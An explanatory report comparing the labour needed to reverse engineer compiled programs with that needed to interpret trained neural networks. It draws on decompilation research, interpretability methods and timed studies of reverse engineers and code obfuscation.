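# The labour cost of understanding compiled programs and neural networks

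## What does it mean to understand a program or a network without its design?

Reverse engineering means studying a finished thing to work out its design, function and operation. *SoK* (2025), a survey of language models in reverse engineering, traces the term to the mid-1900s, when military and industrial engineers used it for analysing captured equipment. Software engineers adopted the term in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

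Much of the world's software reaches its users as a binary, the machine code that a processor runs, without the source code that its programmers wrote. Security analysts read binaries to see what a piece of malware does, to look for flaws, or to repair old programs. A trained neural network also has no readable design. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers who want to predict a network's behaviour, control it or check it for dangerous tendencies have to work backwards from the finished product, much as malware analysts do. Both jobs take up a lot of skilled people's time, and how much depends heavily on what counts as understanding.

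### From source code to binary and back

*Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of what goes missing when a program is compiled. A programmer writing in the language C defines a type, `pnt`, for a point with coordinates `x` and `y`. A short function creates two points, sets the coordinates of one, and passes both to another function, `use_pts`. A compiler translates this into machine code, and a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code into source-like code, then produces C again. The middle column below outlines the machine code for an ordinary build.

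| Programmer's line | What the machine code does | Decompiler's line |
|---|---|---|
| `pnt p1, p2;` | sets aside two areas of eight bytes each | `float v1[2], v2[2];` |
| `p1.x = 1.5;` | writes 1.5 into the first four bytes of one area | `v1[0] = 1.5;` |
| `p1.y = 2.3;` | writes 2.3 into the next four bytes | `v1[1] = 2.3;` |
| `use_pts(&p1, &p2);` | passes the addresses of both areas and jumps to `use_pts` | `use_pts(v1, v2);` |

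The code in the right-hand column is correct and puts the same bytes in the same places, but the concept of a point is gone, and so are the names. A reader cannot tell that `v1` and `v2` are points. Even a reader who guesses this must also guess which number is which coordinate and whether the coordinates are Cartesian. In a stripped binary, whose makers have removed the names of functions and variables, the name `use_pts` would be missing too.

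The losses happen at particular steps of compilation, which *LLM4Decompile* (Tan, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes. A preprocessor deletes the comments. The compiler proper converts the cleaned text into assembly, a readable notation for processor instructions. An assembler turns the assembly into zeros and ones, and a linker joins the pieces into a program that runs. A disassembler can easily turn the zeros and ones back into assembly, but recovering the programmer's text from assembly is hard, because machine code deals only in memory and registers (the processor's own small storage slots) and has no place for names or custom types. Sometimes the binary can be read in two ways. Chen and colleagues describe an array of three characters followed by one byte of padding, which the compiler inserted to line up the next variable. In memory this looks the same as an array of four characters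 whose last element the program never uses.

Loops and conditions are a middle case. A decompiler can rebuild them, though often in a form the programmer would not have chosen. In Tan and colleagues' example, the decompiler was Ghidra, a free toolkit from the US National Security Agency. It turned one `for` loop inside another into a `do-while` loop inside a `while` loop, replaced `num[i]` with arithmetic on memory addresses, and gave the function's return type as `undefined4`, a placeholder. Optimisation, in which the compiler tries to make a program faster, makes the decompiled code differ even more from the source. *SLaDe* (Armengol-Estapé, Woodruff and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a short function that adds a constant to the elements of an array. Compiling it at a high optimisation setting produced 55 lines of assembly, with several loops where the source had one. Ghidra's version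 was correct but long and hard to read.

The binary keeps the program's exact behaviour. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues give the usual definition of "same behaviour", in which two functions s and c are equivalent if s(x) = c(x) for every input x in their domain D. No general procedure can decide this when D is infinite, so they compare the two functions on a finite set of inputs. Agreement raises confidence that the functions are equivalent but proves nothing about untested inputs.

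A few of the programmer's own words also survive, chiefly the text that a program displays and the names of the system functions it calls. These help analysts a lot. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) watched 16 experienced reverse engineers retrace a recent job, and 15 of them had started by listing such clues. One had run the program, seen a pop-up about the limits of the free version, and searched the disassembly for the pop-up's wording to find the licence check nearby.

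### A trained network in the same terms

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah proposed treating a neural network as a compiled program for an unusual kind of machine in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022). In this comparison, the network's weights, the numbers set by training, correspond to the program's binary, and its architecture, the scheme of layers that uses those numbers, corresponds to the processor. The network's internal activity corresponds to the contents of memory, and a feature, a direction in that activity that tends to stand for one recognisable thing, corresponds to a variable. Olah argued that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody could understand a program or a network by trying them all. Programmers can still understand programs because the code is a finite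 description of what happens on every input, and a network's weights are a finite description too. Olah concluded that interpreting a network should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. The essay is an informal note, and whether experience with binaries carries over to networks is disputed.

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer, roughly, multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule. The weights are the same for every input, but the intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input. A neuron is one position in such a list.

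Anyone who has the weights can compute every one of these steps, but doing so helps surprisingly little with understanding the network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Although they had a complete description of such networks, neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how one tells a cat from a dog. The training code is readable, but it describes how to make the network and doesn't contain what the network learned from its data.

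Studying a network one neuron at a time, as an analyst might study a program one variable at a time, often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons and spreads each feature over many neurons. For example, the activity of a layer with only two neurons can be drawn as a point on a plane. Three features can be represented on that plane as arrows 120 degrees apart. Each neuron then responds to at least two of the three features, but the network can still tell the features apart as long as they seldom occur together.

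The definition of a feature is less settled than the word's wide use suggests. Olah gives the easy definition, a meaningful property of the input that the network encodes as a direction, but objects that it excludes features people do not understand. Defining a feature as any function of the input is too loose, because it admits both a "car detector", which seems to pick out something real, and a "car and cat detector", which looks like an arbitrary mixture. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfying formal definition.

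A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that researchers train to split another network's activity into features. It takes a list of activations a, computes from it a much longer list f of feature strengths, and uses f to build an approximation â of the original. Training pushes down the sum

‖a − â‖² + λ·S(f)

where the left-hand term measures the error of the copy, S(f) is a penalty that grows as more features switch on, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The result is a long list of candidate features, only a few of them active at any moment. Somebody, or some other model, still has to look at what sets each one off and give it a name, just as the reader of decompiled code has to work out that `v1` is a point. The copy is also imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature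 SAE. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Whatever the SAE misses, the network was using.

Features become an explanation when someone shows how they connect. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the words "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model finished the acronym with "DAG". Using a method related to the SAE, they found three main paths, which started from features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word's features strengthened features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these in turn strengthened a feature for producing "DAG". Other features indicated that the text was inside an acronym beginning with N.

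The diagram behind this account is an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced which others while the model answered one prompt. Even after automatic pruning, the graph often contains hundreds of features and other nodes, with tens of thousands of connections. Researchers produced the three simple paths by grouping similar features and choosing what to show. A known limitation is that the graph shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it.

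### Levels of understanding

A person can have a complete copy of a program's binary or a network's weights and understand none of it. Understanding therefore has to be judged by what the person can do with the program or network. There are at least four possible standards, and they take different amounts of labour to meet.

In the most modest sense, understanding a program or network means answering one question about it. An engineer in Votipka and colleagues' study wanted to know whether a program could read a piece of memory before anything had been written to it. Of the four paths through the relevant function, two wrote to the memory and two returned −1, which made the calling code quit. The engineer concluded that the program could not, and needed to know very little else about it. Such answers still take time. Votipka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people needed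 39 minutes on average to answer common malware questions about decompiled snippets of under 150 lines.

Explaining one part takes more work. The engineer could stop once every path was closed, but an explanation of the function would have to cover what it is for and how it works. For networks, Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into decomposing the network, describing what the pieces do, and testing the descriptions. If a test fails, the researcher returns to an earlier step. Ameisen and colleagues tested their descriptions by strengthening or weakening features and checking whether the rest of the model changed as the graph implied, which it mostly did, with some deviations. The acronym circuit is an explanation at this level, and it covers a single prompt.

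Safety researchers usually mean the level of understanding at which they can predict behaviour on new inputs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that such prediction is always feasible. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, and three rules are enough never to lose one. Nobody has found a comparably short list for Go, where any small set of rules leaves out much of what good play requires. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks trained on the everyday world to resemble Go, since that world is full of particulars (what balloons are made of, who tends to carry them) that follow from no general principle. If understanding requires a compact description of everything a network does, it may be impossible.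 The definition from Sharkey and colleagues is easier to meet because it includes other practical goals, and a person might predict one dangerous kind of behaviour without a theory of the other kinds.

The most demanding level is reconstructing the whole. For binaries, this has a precise version called "perfect decompilation", in which the recovered source code compiles to the same binary, byte for byte (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026, *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*). Even fixing the errors that stop decompiled code from compiling, a much smaller task, takes experienced analysts 90 minutes to 8 hours, according to a range cited in *Refining Decompiled C Code with Large Language Models* (2023). The nearest equivalent for networks is Lillicrap and Kording's idea of a language in which engineers could write a capable image recogniser or Go player directly, without training,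 though they had no such language to offer.

The levels of understanding do not follow a strict order. A disassembler's output can be converted back into the original binary but explains almost nothing, so a reconstruction counts as understanding only if people can read it. The labour cost of reaching one level is also a poor guide to the cost of reaching another.

### Units of labour

Person-hours are the total working time of everyone on a task, while serial hours count only the time during which at least one person was working. Three analysts who work side by side for four hours spend 12 person-hours but 4 serial hours. If they work their four hours one after another, both figures are 12.

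Machine time is easier to compare in dollars than in minutes, since a minute on one computer can cost far more than a minute on another. Some of that money is spent before any analysis begins. Ameisen and colleagues describe training their feature-finding network as a significant up-front cost, which they spread over all the circuits they later trace with it.

The most useful scale so far for how much someone has understood, as opposed to the hours or dollars spent, comes from *Decompiling the Synergy*, by Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026). They gave 48 people, half of them self-described experts, two small programs to reverse engineer and asked them to explain in writing how to get at a protected file. An explanation earned one point for each of seven facts, for instance that the program encrypts files or that its method of deriving keys is flawed, and an eighth for a fully correct solution.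 The total is the understanding score, and dividing it by the minutes spent gives the understanding rate. Two graders working separately agreed on 753 of 768 points.

Their results show why time alone misleads. On the program called Secrets, an encrypted file manager, experts took 69.3 minutes on average and novices 69.9. Going by the clock, experience made no difference. But the experts scored 4.21 and the novices 2.46. Participants chose for themselves when to stop, so the clock mostly recorded how long people were willing to go on. (Both averages mix sessions with and without help from a language model, which each participant had on one of the two programs.)

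The rate, however, rewards giving up early. Noticing that the files can be encrypted earns as much as spotting the flaw in the keys. Someone who finds three easy facts in 20 minutes scores 0.15 points a minute, while someone who finds all seven in 100 minutes scores 0.07, though only the second person could explain the program. A study therefore needs to report both the score and the time.

The score can be used to grade machines as well as people. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, used the same two programs and the same seven facts to grade agents, which are language models that work through a task by calling tools over many steps. The score is harder to use when the thing to be understood is a network instead of a program. Basque and colleagues could write an answer key because they had designed the programs themselves, but nobody has one for a trained network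 unless someone planted the answer in advance.

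## How long do skilled people take to understand a compiled program, and does size matter?

In the best-measured experiment, experts spent a little over an hour on each of two programs of 427 and 461 lines. They could then explain between half and two thirds of what the researchers were looking for. The other experiments with published times also used small programs. The evidence for larger programs consists of extrapolations, calendar dates and analysts' own recollections. Size matters, but how much depends on whether the task lets people leave most of the program unread.

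### An hour on 400 lines

Basque and colleagues ran this experiment between 2024 and 2025. Their 48 participants spent a total of 109 hours on two programs: Secrets, the encrypted file manager, and RPC, which imitates a server that takes commands over a network.

RPC encodes, compresses and encrypts its messages, and only a user called admin may load the protected file. To get at it, a participant had to find the admin's login details in the code, notice that a key came from the computer's clock and so was easy to guess, and work out which commands to send. In Secrets, the command for showing a file also opens files in other users' folders, including one that holds a hash (a short fingerprint) of the admin's key. The key depends on only two bytes, so an attacker can try the 65,536 possibilities until one matches the hash.

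Participants worked in a web browser with IDA Pro, a widely used commercial disassembler and decompiler. They could read the code but not run it. The averages below include sessions with and without help from a language model.

| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 26 | 26 |
| Lines of code | 427 | 461 |
| Experts: average time | 64.6 minutes | 69.3 minutes |
| Experts: average understanding score (of 8) | 5.4 | 4.2 |
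| Novices: average time | 70.7 minutes | 69.9 minutes |
| Novices: average understanding score (of 8) | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Basque and colleagues designed the programs with a team of 13 experienced reverse engineers, who expected experts to need up to an hour and novices up to two. The experts took about as long as expected but mostly did not reach a full solution. The novices gave up, or thought they were done, long before the two hours were up. In 20 of the 96 explanations, the participant misdescribed part of the program or described something that wasn't in it.

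Both programs resemble the puzzles in capture-the-flag contests, where security enthusiasts compete to break into programs written for the purpose. Of the 48 participants, 39 agreed that the two were good examples of real software. But unlike an analyst looking for flaws in a commercial program, someone solving such a puzzle knows that an answer exists and that somebody expects it to be found within an hour or two.

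### Experts and novices

On the program they worked on without a language model, experts scored 4.79 on average and novices 3.12. The experts' understanding rate was 0.08 points a minute. Basque and colleagues give the novices' rate as 0.06 in one passage and 0.04 in another, so the experts were between a third faster and twice as fast.

*RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) found a much wider gap. Experts took 92 minutes on average to solve its two puzzles, and novices took 340. Each puzzle was to find the input that made a program print a success message. One program printed it when a third client connected over the network, and the other when given a sorted list of at least four numbers and the right command letter. The programs had 146 and 207 lines, and participants saw only disassembled code, with no decompiler. Of the 95 people who responded to the invitation, 72 solved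 both puzzles, spending 272 hours in total.

Part of that gap comes from how the researchers defined an expert. They first asked people how often they reverse engineered binaries. The slowest person who answered "often" or "usually" had taken 172 minutes, so the researchers classed anyone slower than that as a novice and everyone else as an expert. They also published the times grouped only by how often people did this work, and the gap is still large. The average was 301 minutes for people who hardly ever did it, 233 for those who sometimes did, 86 for those who often did, and 40 for the three who did it daily.

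Years of experience seem to predict success less well than regular practice does. In *A Task Analysis of Static Binary Reverse Engineering for Security*, Nyre-Yu, Butler and Bolstad (2022) gave 12 analysts at a large company, all with at least two years' experience, a small program that controlled the lock on a device. The program was supposed to check a password, or how recently someone had entered one, but it also unlocked the device for anyone who ran it with more than five arguments. Four analysts found this flaw within the session, after 73 minutes on average. They had between 2 and 10 years of experience, while all three analysts with more than 15 years missed it.

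Twelve people are far too few to show that experience doesn't help. The conditions were also awkward, since the analysts had to think aloud and could not run the program, and 11 said they were somewhat unfamiliar with IDA Pro or parts of it. Nyre-Yu and colleagues ask readers not to treat their times as a measure of performance. Even so, two thirds of these practising analysts failed to find a single planted flaw in a small program in a session of up to two hours. An average over only the people who succeed, like the one from Mantovani and colleagues, omits such failures and makes the work look quicker than it is.

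### From 400 lines to a million

Dividing each program's length by the experts' average time gives 397 lines an hour for RPC and 399 for Secrets. The same calculation for the experts in *RE-Mind* gives about 230 lines an hour (353 lines in 92 minutes), but those experts had no decompiler, and their average covers only people who solved both puzzles. All the figures in the table below are extrapolations of the two rates to larger programs.

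| Size of program | At 400 lines an hour (partial understanding) | At 230 lines an hour (puzzle solved, no decompiler) |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 lines | 43 hours | 74 hours |
| 1,000,000 lines | 2,500 hours | 4,300 hours |

At the faster rate, one person working 40 hours a week would need about a week for 17,000 lines and over 14 months for a million.

There is little reason to trust these numbers, because the table assumes that a program twice as long takes twice as long to understand. Basque and colleagues made their two programs equal in size and difficulty to compare people's work with and without a language model fairly, so their data can't be used to estimate how time changes with size.

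That assumption could be too optimistic. In a larger program, more parts can affect one another, and a reader may have to go back to the same code more often. Even in the two small programs, participants returned to long functions more than to short ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.76 between a function's length and the number of revisits (1 would mean that the longer function always had more). At 400 lines an hour, participants also earned only part of the available points, and nobody knows how much more time the rest would have taken.

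For most practical tasks, though, the assumption is probably much too pessimistic, because the rate counts every line in the program, including those that nobody needed to read. A better rough model is

T = N × s / v

where T is the time in hours, N is the number of lines in the program, s is the share of them that a person has to read for the task, and v is the number of lines that the person can work through in an hour. The extrapolation holds s constant as N grows. If a task in the million-line program required only a tenth of the share that the small puzzles did, the 2,500 hours would shrink to 250. If the task required the same 300 lines however large the program was, size would hardly matter once the person had found them.

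### What experts leave unread

The best evidence that experienced people read selectively comes from Votipka and colleagues, who watched 16 of them retrace recent jobs on malware, firmware, applications and system software. They worked in three phases. They began with an overview, in which most of them listed the program's text and system functions, to get a rough idea of which parts were worth opening. They then scanned those parts for recognisable patterns without reading line by line. One engineer explained that it was easy to get "caught in the weeds" when there was something better to look at elsewhere. Once they had a specific question, they moved to focused experimentation, usually running the program under chosen conditions to check whether it did what they expected. After getting an answer, they went back to scanning with a new question.

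Much of the skill lay in deciding what to ignore. One engineer avoided any function that a hundred other places in the program referred to, reasoning that it was probably an error check added by the compiler. Another suspected that an encryption routine was Blowfish, a published algorithm. Instead of working through the routine, he downloaded a public version, compared its structure with the code, and ran both on a file of zeros to see whether the outputs matched. A third had started reading a function line by line when he noticed that it counted from 0 to 51 and used a variable called "hold". He concluded that it handled a deck of cards in a poker game and stopped reading.

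Nine of the 16 engineers sometimes read line by line, when the code was simple or when running the program would have taken too much setup. Votipka and colleagues never saw anyone do this for more than 50 lines. The engineers recalled that the original jobs had taken from several hours to weeks, but these times are reported without program sizes, so they can't be turned into a rate. Still, an engineer who closely reads at most 50 lines at a time, chosen for their likely relevance, will not take a thousand times longer on a program a thousand times larger.

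Mantovani and colleagues measured this kind of selection directly. Their website blurred the whole program except for the basic block under the participant's mouse pointer, so it could record which blocks each person looked at and for how long. (A basic block is a run of instructions that the processor always executes from start to finish.) The two programs had 155 blocks between them, of which only 94 (61%) lay on the route to a solution. The median expert never opened 24 of the blocks, while the median novice never opened 6. Experts also dismissed 22% of the blocks after a single look of under two seconds, compared with 7% for novices.

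On the larger program, the five fastest experts looked at 60 to 80% of the blocks before finishing, and the five slowest looked at 80 to 100%. The fastest moved through the program steadily and stopped when they had what they needed, without first making a quick survey of the whole program, as programmers reading source code often do.

Mantovani and colleagues regard this ability to ignore irrelevant code as one of the essential differences between experts and novices, but their timings suggest that it saved little time on programs this small. In the 207-line program, five functions were irrelevant to the solution. Going by median times, experts spent about 5 of their 57 minutes on these functions and novices about 18 of their 210, which is between 8 and 9% for both groups. If the novices had skipped all five, they would still have taken more than three times as long as the experts, because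 they were slower on the relevant code.

The longest irrelevant function in Basque and colleagues' Secrets program lists files and takes up 107 of the program's 461 lines. No one needed it to solve the puzzle, and describing it earned no points. Novices went back to it far more often than experts did.

Among the code that people do have to read, length turns out to be a poor guide to time. For the blocks that participants had to understand, Mantovani and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 between the number of instructions in a block and the total time spent on it. Length therefore accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation. They also picked out 20 blocks that held up several novices but not the experts, and 16 of these had fewer than six instructions. The trouble usually came from an unfamiliar instruction, or from having to picture how data was laid out in memory. (The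 blurring slowed everyone down and made quick glances harder, so the absolute times are probably too long.)

Selection can be more extreme in hardware. Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2020), in *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes*, asked eight trained students to remove a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a design's owner, from a digital circuit. Only 54 of the circuit's 4,653 components related to the watermark. That is just over 1%, compared with 61% of the blocks in the puzzles from Mantovani and colleagues. A circuit isn't a program, and in both cases the researchers decided how much irrelevant material to include, but the comparison shows how far the share s can fall when the question is narrow and the object is large. Becker and colleagues note that people who reverse engineer large circuits commonly want something narrower than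 a full understanding.

### When nothing can be skipped

Some tasks fix s at 100%. The clearest example is perfect decompilation, where the rewritten source has to compile to the original machine code. Burk, Pagani and colleagues ran a 24-hour perfect decompilation contest in November 2020, described in *Decomperson* (2022). They supplied 23 programs of 14 to 152 lines, averaging 57, written in five languages. Contestants typed their attempt into a web page, which compiled it and showed where the result differed from the target, usually within two seconds.

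In the contest, 188 people made 35,530 attempts and produced 329 perfect reconstructions, counting one for each program that a team completed. That is one success for every 108 attempts. Of the 188 people, 91 achieved at least one. The two best teams each reconstructed 22 of the 23 programs, or 1,229 lines. If they worked through the whole contest, each team reconstructed about 51 lines an hour, whereas a single expert in Basque and colleagues' study got through 400. The gap per person may be larger, since teams could have any number of members and Burk and colleagues do not give the hours that each person worked.

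The organisers made the task easier by leaving the function names in the programs, supplying some starter code and telling everyone which compiler to use. But exact reconstruction also takes work that has little to do with understanding. On average, contestants who eventually succeeded had used 70% of their time when their code first passed all the behaviour tests. They spent the rest getting the compiler to produce identical instructions, which took 27% of the time for programs in C++ and 51% for programs in Rust. On the one program that nobody completed, the two best teams passed every test and matched at least 90% of the machine code.

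Even in this contest, size explains only part of the time people took. The organisers gave each program points for its expected difficulty, which they judged mainly by size, and the points correlated closely with the amount of machine code (0.83). They correlated less closely with the average time people took to solve the program (0.54). Size also depends on whether one counts lines of source code or assembly. One line of C became 3.6 lines of assembly on average, while one line of Swift became 16. A 55-line Swift program for comparing dates became 1,008 lines of assembly, more than the 647 lines produced from a 152-line C++ program for managing an inventory. A rate in source lines per hour measured on C programs therefore can't be applied to other languages without at least adjusting for this difference.

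Volunteers have reconstructed whole commercial games in the same way. VGC's *Zelda 64 has been fully decompiled* reports that a fan group took nearly two years to turn all the code of *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* into C, and that fans had earlier spent two years on *Super Mario 64*, finishing in 2019. According to Kotaku's *Ocarina Of Time’s Source Code Has Been Reverse Engineered* (2021), the Zelda group had dozens of members, who at one stage doubted they would ever match every function. Android Authority's *Goodbye, emulators* (2024) reports that the same group's reconstruction of *Majora's Mask*, another Zelda game, reached 100% in December 2024 after more than three years.

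These projects show that people can reconstruct a complete commercial product, but the reports give only calendar time, not hours worked. Over two years, two dozen volunteers would have put in about 5,000 person-hours at two hours a week each, or 25,000 at ten hours a week. An earlier progress report, VGC's *Zelda 64 decomp project nears completion, increasing chance of PC port*, put the *Ocarina of Time* project at 91% after more than 18 months. These dates are too imprecise to show whether the last functions took longer than the rest, as the final stage of the *Decomperson* contest suggests they would.

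### Analysts at work

Companies analyse malware every day, but the same file can call for very different amounts of work, so an average time per sample would mostly reflect what clients had asked for. For *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 professional analysts from 18 companies. One mainly wanted to know whether a file was harming a client, so that he could block it and the internet addresses it contacted. Seven tracked the attackers' wider techniques, which requires all the work that blocking does and a good deal more. An analyst who wrote reports for clients said that the work ranged from a basic triage to "a full exhaustive analysis".

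Difficulty also matters. Yong Wong and colleagues found that analysts were more likely to combine running a sample with reading its code when the sample was more complex. Nyre-Yu and colleagues write that a single program can take days, weeks or months, and participants in the study by Votipka and colleagues similarly reported several hours to weeks. None of these ranges comes from a timed record.

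*Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI* (2025) calls precise measurement of analysis time impossible. Its authors did not know how much effort earlier analysts had put into the samples they wanted to compare, and writing conference articles had slowed their own work. The time also depends on the analyst's skill, the level of detail wanted, and whether the analyst has seen a similar sample before. Even timing the work with a stopwatch would be imprecise, because reverse engineers who get stuck often turn to something else and keep thinking about the problem in the background. The paper instead uses estimates based on its authors' years of experience and warns that any of them could be off by a day.

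Skilled professionals are also hard to recruit for these studies. Most of the *Decomperson* contestants were students or hobbyists, and few were paid to reverse engineer. Mantovani and colleagues recruited students and contest players. Basque and colleagues included experts from six security companies alongside students and academic researchers, but let participants classify themselves as experts or novices. Becker and colleagues wanted to study professionals but recruited only one hardware expert. They explain that such experts are few, work mainly for government agencies and a handful of specialised companies, and are generally unavailable to researchers.

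## How much time does deliberate obfuscation add?

Obfuscation means changing a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. Companies use it to protect licence checks and secret keys, and malware authors use it to slow down analysts. In the experiments with the clearest timings, students who succeeded took between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long on obfuscated code as on clear code. In other experiments, far fewer students succeeded when the code was obfuscated, but those who did took about the same time whatever the protection. Very few comparable timings exist for professionals.

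### Five ways to obscure one line

Suppose a racing game contains the line `if (fuel > 0) { move(); fuel = fuel - 1; }`, and a player wants to delete the subtraction so that the car never runs out of fuel.

Identifier renaming replaces meaningful names with meaningless ones, as in `if (q7 > 0) { x2(); q7 = q7 - 1; }`. It doesn't slow the program down, and nobody can recover the original names, but the program's structure stays the same. A stripped binary has already lost its names, so renaming matters most for languages such as Java, whose compiled form normally keeps them.

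An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome the obfuscator knows but a reader can't easily see. The game's line might go inside `if (n * (n + 1) % 2 == 0)`, which checks whether the product of two neighbouring whole numbers is even. It always is, because one of the two must be even. The `else` branch never runs, so the obfuscator can fill it with a faulty copy of the line, say one that adds fuel. Someone who only reads the code has to consider both versions, but running the program can show which branch it takes.

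Control-flow flattening cuts the code into pieces and puts them side by side in a loop. A variable, here `s`, decides which piece runs next:

```
s = 4;
while (s != 2) {
  switch (s) {
    case 7: fuel = fuel - 1; s = 2; break;
    case 4: s = (fuel > 0) ? 9 : 2; break;
    case 9: move(); s = 7; break;
  }
}
```

The program starts at piece 4, checks the fuel, goes to piece 9 and then piece 7, and stops when `s` reaches 2. When a program has hundreds of pieces, a reader has to trace `s` through the code to recover an order that the original layout made obvious.

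Code splitting moves part of the calculation to a server the company controls. The player's copy might then contain `fuel = ask_server();`, with no subtraction to delete. This only suits programs that are online anyway, and every exchange with the server takes time.

Virtualisation translates the code into instructions for a processor that exists only inside the program. The reader finds a string of numbers such as `17 03 5C 08` and an interpreter, a loop that looks up each number and carries out the matching step. The reader has to work out what the invented instructions mean before they can understand the line about fuel. None of the timings below come from virtualised code.

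### Missing names and fake branches

Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no general method can obfuscate every program perfectly, but their proof does not establish how long an imperfect method will delay an attacker. Even a short delay helps a company that will soon release a new version of the program. *The Effectiveness of Source Code Obfuscation* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2009) reported two experiments that measured the delay from renaming. The experiments gave 32 master's and PhD students the decompiled code of two Java programs, a racing game of 1,215 lines and a chat program of 1,030. Each student worked on one program with its original names and on the other with random ones. For each program, the students had to answer two questions, such as which lines count the car's laps, and make two changes, such as stopping the fuel from running down.

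Students correctly completed two to four times as many tasks per minute when the code kept its original names. Ceccato and colleagues inferred that a successful attack on renamed code takes two to four times as long. But this figure combines the effects of slower work and more wrong answers. Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013) separated these effects in *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency of source code obfuscation*. They also added three experiments, bringing the total to 74 students, and tested opaque predicates as well as renaming. The times below are averages for correct answers only.

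| Obfuscation and students | Task | Minutes, clear → obfuscated | Ratio | Correct, clear → obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming, 10 master's | Question | 7.4 → 19.0 | 2.6 | 61% → 40% |
| Renaming, 22 PhD | Question | 4.8 → 12.5 | 2.6 | 61% → 61% |
| Opaque predicates, 16 master's | Question | 4.2 → 5.2 | 1.2* | 63% → 68% |
| Renaming, 10 master's | Change | 11.4 → 14.8 | 1.3* | 83% → 40% |
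| Renaming, 22 PhD | Change | 4.5 → 9.9 | 2.2 | 87% → 60% |
| Opaque predicates, 16 master's | Change | 5.6 → 8.6 | 1.5 | 66% → 79% |

(* The difference in time could be due to chance.)

Renaming more than doubled the time in three of its four comparisons, and it made students much more likely to get a change wrong. Opaque predicates added between a quarter and a half to the time and did not measurably reduce accuracy. Ceccato and colleagues were surprised that renaming, the simpler method, worked better. They also compared the two methods directly, in two groups of 13 students. Bachelor's students needed 32.9 minutes for a correct answer on renamed code and 17.9 minutes on code with opaque predicates, but master's students showed no clear difference.

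The likely reason is that these tasks depended on finding the right place in the code. Students reported that renaming made the relevant code hard to find, while opaque predicates did not. A word like "fuel" is the kind of clue that the engineers observed by Votipka and colleagues searched for at the start of a job. The opaque predicates tripled the length of the racing game, to 3,783 lines, but people could leave most of the extra code unread. This is some of the better evidence that time does not grow in proportion to length, although the added code was junk and a real program three times as long would contain more code that mattered.

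A company may care more about the fastest attacker than the average one, because the first person to break a protection can publish the method. Ceccato and colleagues therefore also compared the quickest correct answers. On the question with the largest gap, which was about the chat program, the fastest master's student with the original names took 1 minute and the fastest without them took 25. The researchers conclude that renaming can make the fastest attack 10 to 25 times slower. That range comes from single people on the tasks with the widest gaps. In four of the eight tasks, the fastest PhD student with renamed code was at least as quick as the fastest with the original names.

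Other kinds of obfuscation may cause longer delays. *Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs Protected with Obfuscation* (Regano, Canavese and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which merging several variables into one slowed attacks by a factor of six. That experiment had 15 participants and used programs of 62 and 238 lines.

### When a time limit hides the delay

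Viticchié, Regano and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Assessment of the Effort Needed to Attack Programs*, gave 87 master's students the source code of a small space game written in C and two hours to make the ship move two places for each key press instead of one. Some students had the complete code. For the others, a server ran part of the movement calculation, either as one block of 28 statements or as eight fragments of one or two statements each.

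| Version | Succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete code | 25 of 28 (89%) | 94 minutes |
| One large block on the server | 20 of 30 (67%) | 93 minutes |
| Eight small fragments on the server | 15 of 29 (52%) | 99 minutes |

The protection stopped some people, but the times hardly differ because, according to Viticchié and colleagues, students tended to use the whole two hours whichever version they had. The researchers suspect that the small fragments worked better by cutting more of the links between parts of the calculation, which left students with 17 messages between game and server to understand, compared with 5 for the large block.

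The protection's effectiveness depended heavily on how students attacked the program. When they had the complete code, just over half edited the movement function itself. When the large block was on the server, only 5 of the 30 students tried this, and one succeeded. Another 15 left the function alone and changed the code around it, for instance by calling it twice for each key press, and 14 succeeded.

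Regano and colleagues ran a larger experiment on control-flow flattening, with 152 master's students in Turin. They planted a bug in each of three small C programs. In the tic-tac-toe game, for example, the computer won whenever the player completed a line. Students first fixed a bug in unobfuscated code as a warm-up, then had 70 minutes for each of two flattened programs. One program had a single layer of flattening, which either cut the code into more pieces or used opaque predicates to disguise the variable that picks the next piece. The other program had both kinds of flattening, one on top of the other.

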